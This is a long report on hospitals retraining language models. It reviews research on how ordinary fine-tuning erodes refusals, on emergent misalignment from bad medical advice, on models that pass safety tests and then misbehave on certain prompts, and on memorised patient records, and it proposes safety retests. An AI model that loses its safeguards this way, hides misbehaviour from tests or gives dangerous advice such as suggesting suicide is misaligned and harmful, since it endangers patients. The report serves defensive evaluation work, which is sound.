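Ten hospitals that each see 60 sepsis cases a year have 600 in total, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 2.4 percentage points. They can do this without pooling their records through federated evaluation, which Saini and colleagues recommend. Each hospital runs the same analysis on its own computers and shares only the totals. The hospitals still need one definition of sepsis, comparable data and someone to check that each site has labelled its cases correctly. A small hospital could get its analysis code and statistical advice from a larger partner, which would save much of the 115 hours.

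An average can hide a bad result at one hospital. If nine of the hospitals have a sensitivity of about 92% and the tenth has 75%, the group's average is still 90%. The tenth hospital therefore has to look at its own 60 cases as well. Comparing its result with the other nine would prompt it to look for a fault, whereas on its own it might accept 45 out of 60 as the best anyone can do.

The larger difficulty is that pooled results describe one model only if every hospital uses the same one. If ten hospitals have each fine-tuned the base model on their own records, they have ten different models, and the average result shows how well local fine-tuning tends to work. That can help an eleventh hospital decide whether to try it, but it doesn't show whether that hospital's own version is safe.

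The hospitals could more easily share the work of checking discharge summaries. They could write a common set of fictitious patient records and agree on the facts that each summary must contain. Reviewers would then know the right answers without spending seven minutes reading each record. Every hospital would still have to review some of its own summaries, because invented records are usually tidier than real ones.

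A group of small hospitals would get the best evidence by adopting one model, freezing it and testing it together. But passing a model to an unrelated hospital adds legal risk in the United States and currently ends the in-house exemption in the EU. Small hospitals therefore have a legal reason to keep separate models, even though none of them has enough patients to test its own.

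## Does a model's safety behaviour survive local retraining?

Retraining a model on harmless data can weaken its safety behaviour, meaning the refusals, warnings and caution that the developer trained in. The loss has varied from almost nothing in some experiments to a near collapse in others, and it matters far more for some hospital tools than for others. Local validation can miss it because it measures how well the model does the job the hospital gave it, while safety behaviour mostly appears on other inputs. A hospital can check 300 discharge summaries without learning how its retrained model would answer a question about a lethal dose.

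### How developers train it in

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, some of it dangerous. At this stage it rarely refuses anything. The developer then trains it on example conversations, including some where the right reply is to decline a harmful request or to tell someone to call an ambulance. Then people or another model compare pairs of replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

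These later stages adjust the same parameters that hold the model's grammar and medical knowledge, so a hospital can't fine-tune the medical part and leave a separate safety part alone. LoRA has the same problem, because its small correction affects how the model processes every input, including ones that look nothing like a discharge summary.

### Harmless data, more harmful answers

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers, on average, than the originals.

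Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked how reliably anyone can measure this effect. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, after removing safety-related questions. Each run went through its data five times, and they repeated each run with five random seeds, numbers that determine chance details of training such as the order of the examples. They tested 150 saved versions on 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each version fulfilled.

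Harmfulness rose in every case, but it varied between models that should have been equivalent. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%, though only the random seed differed. A hospital would normally train and test once, so it wouldn't know how typical its result was. Even repeated tests of a single model gave different results when the model chose its words partly at random.

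The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to versions without instruction training. If Fraser and colleagues used those versions, some of the increase may come from models learning to answer questions at all, rather than losing refusals they once had. Either way, the variation between seeds is a problem for anyone testing a model.

### Why would harmless training do this?

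The simplest explanation for why a model loses safety behaviour after local retraining is forgetting. If none of the new examples contains a refusal, nothing in the training penalises the model for losing its tendency to refuse.

Fraser and colleagues tested this idea by keeping the questions and replacing the human answers with the Llama model's own. Training on its own answers raised harmfulness much less than training on human ones, and with Dolly's questions the model became slightly safer after the first pass. Fine-tuning itself therefore can't be the main cause of the rise in harmfulness. The result fits the forgetting explanation, because a model learns little new from its own answers. But for the same reason its parameters probably move less, so the result also fits an explanation based on where the parameters go.

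Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give such an explanation. If a model has billions of parameters, training moves it through a space with billions of dimensions, and some directions in that space lead to less safe behaviour. To find one, they trained a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the original parameters from the new ones. They then measured how far ordinary fine-tuning moved the model along that direction:

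drift = Δ*θ* · *v*

Here Δ*θ* is the total change in the parameters and *v* is the unsafe direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose a toy model has only two parameters, and training raises the first by 3 and the second by 4. If the unsafe direction is an increase in the first parameter alone, the model has drifted 3 units in that direction, even though the training data had nothing to do with safety.

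One study tracked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while it trained on 5,000 ordinary examples from the Dolly dataset. At first, the model's drift rose from 0 to about 6, while its score on an automated safety measure fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. If other models behave this way, a short training run could look safe while a somewhat longer one on the same data could do serious damage.

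The experiment shows more than a coincidence, because pushing the original model along the unsafe direction also made it less safe. However, the researchers found that direction by training a model to imitate answers, which is also how ordinary fine-tuning works. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the shared training method rather than anything specific to safety.

Another explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, as research cited by Wang and colleagues suggests. A model that begins "I can't help with" will almost certainly go on to refuse, and one that begins "The usual dose is" will probably give a dose. Fine-tuning on discharge summaries teaches a model to start straight away with "This 72-year-old man was admitted with". If this habit carries over to other requests, the model may skip the refusal at the start of its reply, before it has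 written anything dangerous.

These explanations are compatible. Changes to the first few words must come from changes in the parameters, and forgetting may be how drift appears in the model's behaviour.

### When ordinary data does little damage

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is more reassuring about ordinary data. The researchers fine-tuned three small Llama and Qwen models and tested them on 520 harmful requests. A language model graded each reply from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help with the request. After training on a cleaned version of Alpaca, the three models had average scores between 1.00 and 1.13, so they still refused nearly everything.

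Safety fell when the researchers trained the models to answer a purpose-built set of harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse. One of the Llama models refused 34% of these requests before training and 2% afterwards. The three models' average scores on the harmful requests rose to between 2.08 and 2.82, even though an automated check found nothing harmful in the training data. The models had apparently learned to refuse less in general.

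The effect was weak when the model had little refusal behaviour to unlearn, or when it could fit the training data by learning a narrow rule about one kind of prompt without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

Both conditions suggest that fine-tuning on discharge summaries would weaken safety fairly little. A base model probably seldom refuses to summarise a chart, and all the training inputs look alike, so the model could learn a narrow rule such as "when the input is a patient record, write a summary". Charts that describe overdoses, sexual assault or illegal drugs would be exceptions. If the base model often refuses to summarise these and the hospital trains it to comply, the training pushes the model in the same direction that weakened safety in the experiment. Nobody seems to have tested this on hospital records.

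The small change in this study is hard to reconcile with the collapse of Qwen3-8B. The two studies used different models, datasets and measures of safety. The amount of data may also matter, since the October study normally used 1,000 examples and the drift experiment used 5,000. Severance trained its summariser on a few hundred cases, which is closer to the October study, although its partners had already trained the model on far more medical text.

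### Medical models compared with the originals

Several developers have published medical versions of general models, so researchers can compare each with its general counterpart. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, April 2026) compared 14 such pairs in a test of 72 models. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful commands, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. Another language model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

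Medical training did not consistently change the violation rate. Seven of the 14 medical models had a lower rate than their general counterparts. Across all 14, the average rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.451). This average combines improvements with deteriorations, so it can hide changes in individual models.

Two months later, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result for one of the same models. The researchers asked 15 models 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as deliberate overdose and covert poisoning, and counted the answers that contained anything unsafe. The table compares the two tests.

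| Medical model | Robot commands, compared with the general model | Unsafe answers to questions: general model, then medical model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Safer | 1.6%, then 61.2% (Llama 3.1 version) |
| Aloe, from Llama 3.1 | Less safe | 1.6%, then 23.9% |
| Aloe, from Qwen2.5 | Less safe | 20.7%, then 22.6% |
| Meditron3 | Less safe | Not tested |
| OpenBioLLM | Less safe | 61.8% for the medical model, with no matching general model tested |
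| MedGemma | 4B less safe, 27B safer | Not tested |

UltraMedical did better than its general counterpart at refusing harmful robot commands, but far worse at refusing dangerous questions. In 47.5% of its answers to those questions, it gave guidance concrete enough to act on.

Different starting points may explain part of this contradiction. Llama 3.1's chat model refused almost all the dangerous questions, so UltraMedical could score much worse. On the robot commands, Llama models violated the principles about 81% of the time on average, which left much more room to improve than to get worse. A model that had become worse at issuing robot commands might also look safer, because it would carry out fewer of the harmful ones. Neither test resembles summarising a chart, but the June result is more relevant to a tool that answers typed questions.

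Medical training doesn't always do this much damage. Another medical model in the June test, which also started from Llama 3.1's chat model, gave unsafe answers only 4.8% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's safety depends on how the developer trains it as well as on whether the training data includes medical material.

Aloe is a different case because its developers started from versions of Llama and Qwen that had not yet had safety training. The gap between 1.6% and 23.9% therefore reflects the difference between Meta's safety training and Aloe's, not what Aloe's medical training removed. A hospital that downloads a medical model should find out which version its developer started from, because the medical model may never have had the safety behaviour of the well-known model whose name it carries.

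None of these results predicts how retraining will affect a particular hospital's model. MedGemma's two sizes moved in opposite directions in the same test, so a hospital can't assume a result for one size applies to another.

### Training on bad medical advice

In early 2025, researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, showed that training a model on bad medical advice has a similar effect.

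Researchers generated 6,000 health questions and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. They did the same for subjects such as law, personal finance and car maintenance. They then asked each copy 44 questions, most of them unrelated to its training, and counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Wrong advice on any of the subjects led to misaligned replies, while correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because a reviewer is less likely to notice them.

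The researchers traced the change to patterns of activity inside the model, including one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and suppressing the pattern in the damaged copies improved their behaviour. A plausible explanation is that the model learned from its original training text to write like many kinds of people. Fine-tuning on consistently bad advice may then make it imitate the kind of person who gives such advice and behaves badly in other ways too.

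Unlike this training data, most of what doctors write in ordinary hospital records is competent, and the mistakes are scattered among correct entries. When OpenAI mixed right and wrong answers, the damage depended on the share that were wrong. With data that people had written naturally, OpenAI found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was already slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned.

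*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares training data with the same content in different formats, including medical advice recast as code, and finds that format alone can greatly change how strongly the bad behaviour spreads. A discharge summary isn't a reply to someone who wants advice, so training on faulty summaries may spread it less. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments did not include hospital summaries.

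The risk seems higher if a hospital trains on old messages between staff and patients, because those messages give advice. If a clinic has sent out the wrong fasting instructions for years, the model will learn them, though it is much less likely to start recommending crimes.

If damage of this kind did occur, a general safety test might miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on bad data diluted with good data could pass standard tests and then misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad data. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA with *r* = 8 to train a small Gemma model on deliberately harmful conversations about photographs. On a scale from 0 to 100, its misalignment afterwards was about 1 in a text-only test and 39 in a test that included images. Few hospitals would train on anything like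 that, but one that adapts a model to read X-rays shouldn't rely on a text-only safety test.

### Confidence and invented details

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a sepsis model gives a group of patients a risk of 0.6, about 60% of them should have sepsis. Suppose that after retraining, only 35% of patients with a score of 0.6 have it. The model may still rank patients just as well, leaving its AUC unchanged, but a threshold the hospital chose for the old scores would now produce far more false alarms. The hospital should therefore choose the threshold again after every retraining.

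*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured calibration before and after fine-tuning in 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence-scoring method, and found substantial differences in some. Calibration could also change considerably from one pass through the training data to the next. A hospital that picks the version with the best summaries may therefore not get the most reliable confidence scores.

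There is weak evidence that medical training makes models overconfident. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 44 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-med-7B, a medical model, and 28 points for Molmo-7B, a general one. With a 44-point gap, a model that is 90% confident would be right only 46% of the time. The medical model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The evidence is weak because these are two different models, not one model before and after medical training, so the difference may have other causes.

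It is less clear whether local retraining makes a model invent more. Retraining could reduce invention by teaching the model to stay close to the record, or increase it if the training examples contain details missing from the model's input. Suppose an emergency doctor remembers applying a splint and mentions it in the discharge summary, but the notes given to the model don't mention it. Training on many such pairs teaches the model to include treatments that aren't in the notes. The splint that Severance's model invented may have originated this way, although nobody has shown that it did.

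A hospital can reduce this risk by checking that the accompanying notes support every statement in each training summary. This is manageable for a few hundred examples.

### Memorised patient records

Fine-tuning can also leave pieces of patients' records in the model. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models at Yale to name a patient's disease, using 10,000 real inpatient records. They then gave the models part of a record and looked at what they wrote next. The models reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the identifying details that HIPAA restricts. One record can contain several items, so this figure is not a count of the patients exposed.

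Removing names and dates would have left other potentially sensitive material. Reviewers read 200 of the outputs and found 98 cases of it, such as stigmatised diagnoses, family relationships and details of treatment.

The Yale researchers found more memorisation in larger models and with longer inputs. Changing how randomly the model picks its words made little difference, so a hospital can't solve the problem with that setting. After fine-tuning on a new task, models still retained up to 87% of what they had memorised from an earlier round of medical training.

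*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) points out that the test assumed an attacker who already had the beginning of the patient's note. Someone who knows only a neighbour's name would probably get much less. The Yale figures therefore show that the information is in the model, but not how easily a stranger could extract it.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study led from the university hospital of the Technical University of Munich, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that models can leak personal details that appear only in the text they read during training, and not in the answers they learn to write. When a hospital trains a model to summarise charts, removing names and addresses from the example summaries is therefore not enough if the charts still contain them.

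### A summariser for doctors and a chatbot for patients

Losing the ability to refuse matters little for a summariser that staff operate with one button, since nobody can type a harmful request into it. It matters even less for a sepsis flag, which returns only a score or an alert.

For a summariser, it matters more that the model doesn't fill gaps in the notes with assumptions. If the notes don't give a dose, the summary should leave it out or state that it is missing, not supply the usual one. Safety tests built from harmful requests don't measure this, but the hospital's own review of 300 summaries can if the sample includes charts with gaps.

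Memorisation is a clinical risk in hospitals as well as a privacy risk. Even if staff already have access to the records the model learned from, a detail from one patient's chart could appear in another's summary, and a doctor may then treat the second patient for the first one's allergy or disease.

A tool that lets doctors type their own questions falls somewhere in between. A doctor may have a good reason to ask which drug combinations are lethal, so a model that refuses too readily is a nuisance. Doctors can also recognise many bad answers, but not all, as the least experienced physician in Seoul showed.

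A chatbot for patients needs nearly all the safety behaviour that its developer trained into it. Patients can type anything, no professional reads the reply before they do, and some patients will be frightened, confused or suicidal. OpenAI's experiments included a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Even before any training on bad advice, 7% of its replies counted as misaligned, and its failures included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

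A patient chatbot also has to recognise signs of danger in questions that sound harmless. Someone who asks which antacid is best for a tight chest should be told that they may need an ambulance. A model could refuse every request about weapons and still miss this warning sign, so patient-facing tools need their own safety test. Even genuine medical conversations can teach a model unsafe behaviour. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, and it rated only 27.68% of them as relatively safe.

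The hypothetical hospital may later want to put its fine-tuned summariser behind a patient website, since the server is already running. The review of 300 summaries would not cover this new use. Anyone who could open the website could also extract the memorised records.

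## How can an institution keep and recheck safety behaviour?

A hospital can protect a model's safety behaviour by choosing its training examples carefully, by changing the training method, or by testing the model before and after training and rejecting any version that became less safe. Testing is the cheapest, and without it the hospital can't know whether the other precautions worked. The research on safer training is promising, but nearly all of it uses small models, and little of it uses medical data.

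### Rewriting unsafe medical advice

The most relevant experiment, by Shi and colleagues, began with 100,000 patient-doctor exchanges from an online consultation site. A language model rated fewer than a third of them as relatively safe. In one exchange, a parent wrote that a ten-year-old on antibiotics was cold and sweaty, with a temperature of 93.8°F (34.3°C). A child in that state needs urgent care, but the doctor replied that a low temperature generally does no harm.

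The researchers had a language model rewrite 45,000 of the replies. Five clinicians then reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites, and each reply went through three rounds of review. The researchers pooled the other 20,000 rewrites, unreviewed, with 5,000 unsafe originals, and an algorithm selected 20,000 of these 25,000 examples. The reviewed and selected examples made up the safety-oriented data. The researchers left a further 50,000 exchanges unchanged and unscreened.

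Shi and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on different mixes of the unscreened and safety-oriented data. The safe rate below is the share of replies GPT-4 judged safe when the models answered 466 patient questions. The medical score comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which 262 physicians wrote the marking criteria.

| Safety-oriented share | Llama safe rate | Llama medical score | Qwen safe rate | Qwen medical score |
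|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.98% | 19.94% | 69.74% | 33.46% |
| 25% | 42.71% | 20.51% | 71.89% | 33.89% |
| 50% | 55.58% | 21.28% | 78.54% | 34.20% |
| 75% | 64.16% | 20.10% | 82.62% | 33.19% |
| 100% | 74.68% | 19.80% | 86.27% | 33.02% |

The even mix gave the best medical scores, and the paper presents anything beyond it as a trade-off between safety and capability. The gain in safety looks well worth the loss in capability. Moving from the even mix to safety-oriented data alone lowered Llama's medical score by 1.5 points and raised its safe rate by 19 points. The researchers used a single random seed, so the 1.5-point drop may be due to chance. For a patient chatbot, safety-oriented data alone seems the better choice.

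The choice of base model mattered about as much as the data. Qwen trained only on unscreened exchanges was safer than Llama trained on any mix except the last. But even the safest version of Qwen gave unsafe replies to 64 of the 466 questions, which is too many for a chatbot that patients use unsupervised.

The paper does not report how either model scored before training, so the table can't show how much safety the unscreened data removed. Llama was probably far from perfectly safe before training. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 466 questions and tested an earlier release, Llama 3 8B, without retraining it. Its answers averaged 2.2 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, where only 1 and 2 count as safe, so some of them were unsafe. In a separate test of medical triage by the company Cortico, Llama 3.1 8B, also without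 retraining, missed 316 of 640 serious cases.

### Choosing examples at two levels

The selection algorithm gives each of the *N* examples in the pool a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights average 1. It looks for the weights *w* that minimise

*S*(*θ*′), where *θ*′ is the *θ* that minimises (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *wᵢ* *ℓᵢ*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *ℓᵢ*(*θ*) is the model's error in predicting the reply in example *i*, and *S* is its average error on the replies that clinicians approved. The inner level trains a model on the weighted pool. The outer level adjusts the weights so that the trained model also predicts the approved replies well. Examples that make the model worse at predicting those replies get lower weights.

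An exact solution would require training a new model after every change to the examples' weights. The software instead alternates between two small steps. It adjusts the model towards an approved reply and an example from the pool, then lowers that example's weight according to how badly the model predicts it. A model learning to be cautious predicts reckless advice badly, so reckless examples fall in the ranking. Shi and colleagues also added a penalty that stops a few examples from taking most of the weight, because an algorithm can't rank the rest if their weights are all close to zero.

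Training on the 20,000 selected examples gave Llama a safe rate of 69.31%, compared with 57.30% for the whole pool and 64.67% for SEAL, an earlier selection method. But discarding a random fifth of the pool also raised the rate, to 62.88%. Random removal leaves the proportion of unsafe examples about the same, so this 5.6-point gain must come from shorter training or luck. The new method's lead over SEAL is smaller than that gain, at 4.6 points (about 22 questions).

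The experiment also made selection easier than it would be in practice. The algorithm discarded a fifth of the pool, which was exactly the share of unsafe originals, but a hospital wouldn't know how much to discard. The paper doesn't report a result for the 25,000 reviewed examples alone, so a hospital that had such a set might not need the algorithm.

The method takes far more of clinicians' time than computing time. A complete run took 7.3 hours for Llama and 8.4 hours for Qwen on a single graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Clinicians would have to do 75,000 readings, in three rounds of 25,000 replies. At one minute each, these would take 1,250 hours, more than four times the 280 hours that the invented hospital might spend on validating both its tools. A small hospital could use this method only if someone else supplied the reviewed data.

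The safe rates are approximate. Clinicians checked 480 of the replies and agreed with GPT-4's verdict on 88.8%, but agreement ranged from 82.5% to 97.5% depending on the model and training method. All the questions were in English, and each conversation ended after one reply. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues) tested models in longer Japanese conversations and found that safety scores fell as the conversation went on. A chatbot's safe rate on single questions may therefore be higher than its rate with real patients.

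### Rehearsing safety during training

A neural network that learns a new task tends to lose an old one, a problem that continual learning researchers have worked on for years. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as the old task and tried six of the field's methods. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless school maths problems or programming tasks. The table shows how often the model then gave unsafe answers to harmful requests and how well it did the new task.

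| Method | How it works | Unsafe answers (maths, code) | Task score (maths, code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0%, 46.4% | 24.8%, 20.7% |
| DER | Rehearses safety examples and penalises changes in the model's response to them | 0.5%, 0.5% | 22.0%, 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | Rehearses safety examples, with brief steps of deliberate forgetting | 0.2%, 0.0% | 22.0%, 20.1% |
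| A-GEM | Removes the part of each update that would worsen results on safety examples | 0.9%, 0.4% | 22.6%, 20.7% |
| LwF | Keeps the model's internal response to the new data close to the original's | 2.7%, 4.3% | 20.4%, 18.9% |
| MagMax | Merges the parameters of the safe and fine-tuned models afterwards | 16.0%, 9.3% | 22.8%, 14.6% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for safety | 44.8%, 8.7% | 23.8%, 8.5% |

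Dark experience replay (DER) did best across the paper's wider tests. Before fine-tuning, the software records the scores the safe model gives to possible next words in its replies to harmful requests. Suppose the model, after a question about a lethal dose, scores "I" (as in "I can't help") at 8 and "Take" at 2. If fine-tuning changes these scores to 5 and 4, the penalty is (8 − 5)² + (2 − 4)² = 13. Fine-tuning has to balance this penalty against progress on the new task.

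A hospital doesn't have the developer's safety data, but it can still use DER by recording the base model's scores on public examples of harmful requests before training starts. This preserves only the caution the base model already has.

Mixing safety examples into the training data is simpler still, because the training software stays the same. Alssum and colleagues compared this with DER on maths training data, a tenth of which was deliberately harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 76.7% of harmful requests, compared with 5.8% after mixing and 2.3% after DER. Cutting DER's examples from 250 to 50 raised its rate only to 3.5%. For a small hospital, adding a few hundred safety examples to the training set probably gives the most benefit for the effort of these remedies.

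In the same harmful-data test, DER had the side effect of making the model refuse 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A summariser trained this way might refuse to summarise the chart of a patient who took an overdose. LwF refused only 3.0%, but it failed badly when a fifth of the training data was harmful. The hospital should include some correct summaries of overdose and assault charts among its safety examples, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse them.

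None of these tests used medical data, and the models were small and old. When the new task was sorting film reviews into positive and negative, ordinary fine-tuning left only 6.2% of answers unsafe, perhaps because the model could learn such a simple task without changing much else. This result is encouraging for narrow hospital tools.

### Scoring each training example for risk

Some harmless-looking examples do far more damage than others, and Wang and colleagues, who traced the loss of safety to drift in a model's parameters, also developed a way to find them. Besides the unsafe direction of that drift, they use a safe direction, which they get by training a copy of the model to prefer safe answers. For each example, they calculate the small update *u* it would cause, scale it to length 1, and compute

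risk = *u* · *v*(unsafe) − *u* · *v*(safe)

In a toy model with two parameters, a training example might raise the first by 3 and the second by 4. Scaled to length 1, the update is (0.6, 0.8). If raising the first parameter is unsafe and raising the second is safe, the risk is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the example is slightly protective. For a real model, the software repeats this calculation for each matrix that LoRA adjusts and adds up the results.

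To test the scores, the researchers ranked everyday instructions from the Dolly collection and trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from each of five risk levels. The copy trained on the riskiest group gave unsafe answers to 71.27% of harmful requests, and the copies trained on the next four groups did so for 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55%. A hospital that discarded the riskiest examples might therefore avoid much of the loss of safety, although nobody seems to have tried this on hospital records.

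Scores from one model are also partly useful for others. Qwen's scores put the examples in the right order for Llama 3.1, but Llama still gave unsafe answers 28% of the time with the group they rated safest, compared with less than 5% when the group was selected using Llama's own scores. The method depends on starting from a suitable version of the model. With a poor starting point, the rate of unsafe answers for the group rated riskiest fell from 71% to 38%, which means the scores had missed many of the worst examples.

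A small hospital could first try an easier method, using a ready-made model to grade the safety of each example's text. This separated the riskiest and safest groups by an average of 44 points, compared with 50 for the new method. It ranked the middle groups poorly, but that doesn't matter if the hospital only wants to remove the worst examples. Whichever method it uses, someone should read the examples before deleting them. If they are overdose charts, removing them would leave the model with no training examples of patients for whom a wrong summary could be especially dangerous.

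### What the safety tests measure

MedSafetyBench and PatientSafetyBench are the obvious starting points for a hospital that wants to test its own model, and they measure different things.

*MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,800 harmful requests that violate the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, such as how to pressure a patient into unnecessary surgery. Language models wrote the requests, and 25 doctors each checked a sample of 25. A language model scores each reply from 1 for a full refusal to 5 for full compliance. Half the requests are for testing, and the other half come with model-written refusals for use in training. A hospital could use the training half as its safety examples, as long as it keeps the test half out of training.

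MedSafetyBench mostly concerns misconduct by doctors, and some of its requests are unrealistic. It tests whether a model will help with requests such as falsifying a record, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. It does not test whether a model's ordinary medical advice is sound.

PatientSafetyBench is the set of 466 questions that Shi and colleagues used. It covers dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, acting as an unlicensed doctor, misinformation and prejudice. One question is whether to stop taking insulin when blood sugar is low. GPT-4o wrote the questions, another model filtered them, and Corbeil and colleagues reviewed them by hand. A reply doesn't have to be a refusal to count as safe, so the test suits a chatbot better than MedSafetyBench does. But its questions are short and tidy, and it has no set of harmless requests to catch a model that refuses too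 much. Replies also get credit for general caution, which isn't enough in an emergency.

PatientSafetyBench and MedSafetyBench can give conflicting results for the same model. Med42, a medical version of Llama 3, was slightly safer than the original on PatientSafetyBench, with an average harmfulness of 2.0 against 2.2, but less safe on MedSafetyBench, at 1.82 against 1.57. A hospital that ran only one of the tests could misjudge how medical training had affected the model's safety.

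Other collections fill some of the gaps. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 31,920 borderline health questions that a model might wrongly refuse, and some models refused up to 80% of the hard ones. *CARES* has more than 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm, some of them disguised or framed as role-play. A small hospital would need only a few hundred questions from either.

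### A retest before and after training

The hospital should run the same questions on the base model and the retrained one, with the standing instructions and settings it will use in practice. Without the base model's results, it would have a score but no way to tell what training changed, which is also a limitation of Shi and colleagues' tables. A suite for a patient chatbot might look like the one below. Its limits are illustrative, and the hospital would set its own before training.

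| Part | Questions | Reject the new version if |
|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench, test half | 900 | Its average harmfulness rises by more than 0.2 |
| PatientSafetyBench | 466 | Its safe rate falls by more than 3 points |
| Harmless questions from Health-ORSC-Bench | 300 | It refuses over 5 points more of them |
| Local cases | 100 | It fails any emergency that the base model recognised |

Clinicians would write the local cases in the languages their patients speak, with local drug names and the right emergency number. The cases should include dangerous symptoms described casually, and several conversations in which the danger emerges only in the third or fourth message. A summariser that only staff use doesn't need most of the suite. Its local cases would be charts with gaps the model might fill in, such as missing doses, and material it might refuse to summarise, such as overdoses. The sepsis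 flag doesn't need this retest.

If the model picks its words partly at random, the hospital should run the suite at least three times on each version and take the majority verdict for each question. It also needs to test each retrained version separately, because Fraser and colleagues found that models trained identically except for the random seed can differ by several points.

Comparing the two versions question by question shows more than comparing their averages. Suppose the base model answers 400 of the 466 patient questions safely and the retrained model answers 385 safely, a fall of 3.2 percentage points, which is just over the limit. Suppose also that 40 answers became unsafe and 25 became safe. If retraining had made no overall difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the fall might be chance. A clinician should still read the 40 answers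 that became unsafe. If a dozen of them recommend specific drug doses, the hospital has found a real fault that is hard to see in the average.

A model judge can grade the rest, but if it errs as often as the one in Shi and colleagues' study, about 52 of 466 verdicts will be wrong. Clinicians should therefore also read a random sample of the answers it passed. The judge has to be the same version both times, which is easier to ensure with a downloaded model than with an online service. A downloaded judge also keeps any cases based on real charts inside the hospital.

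The hospital should save each version of the model with its standing instructions, settings and test results, because restoring old parameters under new instructions would create an untested combination.

### Could a small hospital do this?

The suite has 1,766 questions, so three runs on each of two versions produce 10,596 answers. If each answer takes five seconds, the hospital's server needs about 15 hours. Free software such as Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM* can organise the runs and use a model to judge the answers. Paid online models are also cheap to test. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tested 20 models on 900 cases each for $188.36 in total.

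Clinicians' time is again the larger requirement, but it is manageable. Writing 100 local cases at ten minutes each takes 17 hours, and reading 150 answers at three minutes each takes seven or eight. Later retests need only the reading. An engineer might spend several days setting up the suite the first time. The 150-bed hospital could do all of this, and could also mix a few hundred public safety examples into its training data. It could not produce 25,000 clinician-reviewed replies, and it would probably need outside help to score examples by their effect on the model's parameters.

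If the retrained model fails the test suite, the hospital may still be able to use it for some tasks. The server can apply a LoRA adapter only when a physician requests a summary. A patient chatbot on the same server would then run on the base model, with the developer's safety training intact and no memorised records from the hospital's fine-tuning. The hospital should still test the base model with the same suite before patients use it, because a model can miss half of serious cases even without fine-tuning.

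## Who should certify a locally modified model?

Even a hospital that carefully validates its model and retests its safety behaviour is assessing its own work. In the United States, no outside body checks the result unless the FDA asserts its authority over medical devices, and Europe's in-house exemption also leaves the checking largely to the hospital. Several organisations could certify the model, but they would not all certify the same thing.

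### The model, the site or the process

A certificate for a *model* covers one set of parameters, with its instructions and settings, for a stated use. It is easy to enforce when the hospital holds the parameters as a file. The certifier can record a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing any parameter changes the hash, so an inspector can later check that the model on the server is the one that passed. But every retraining produces a new file, which the certificate doesn't cover.

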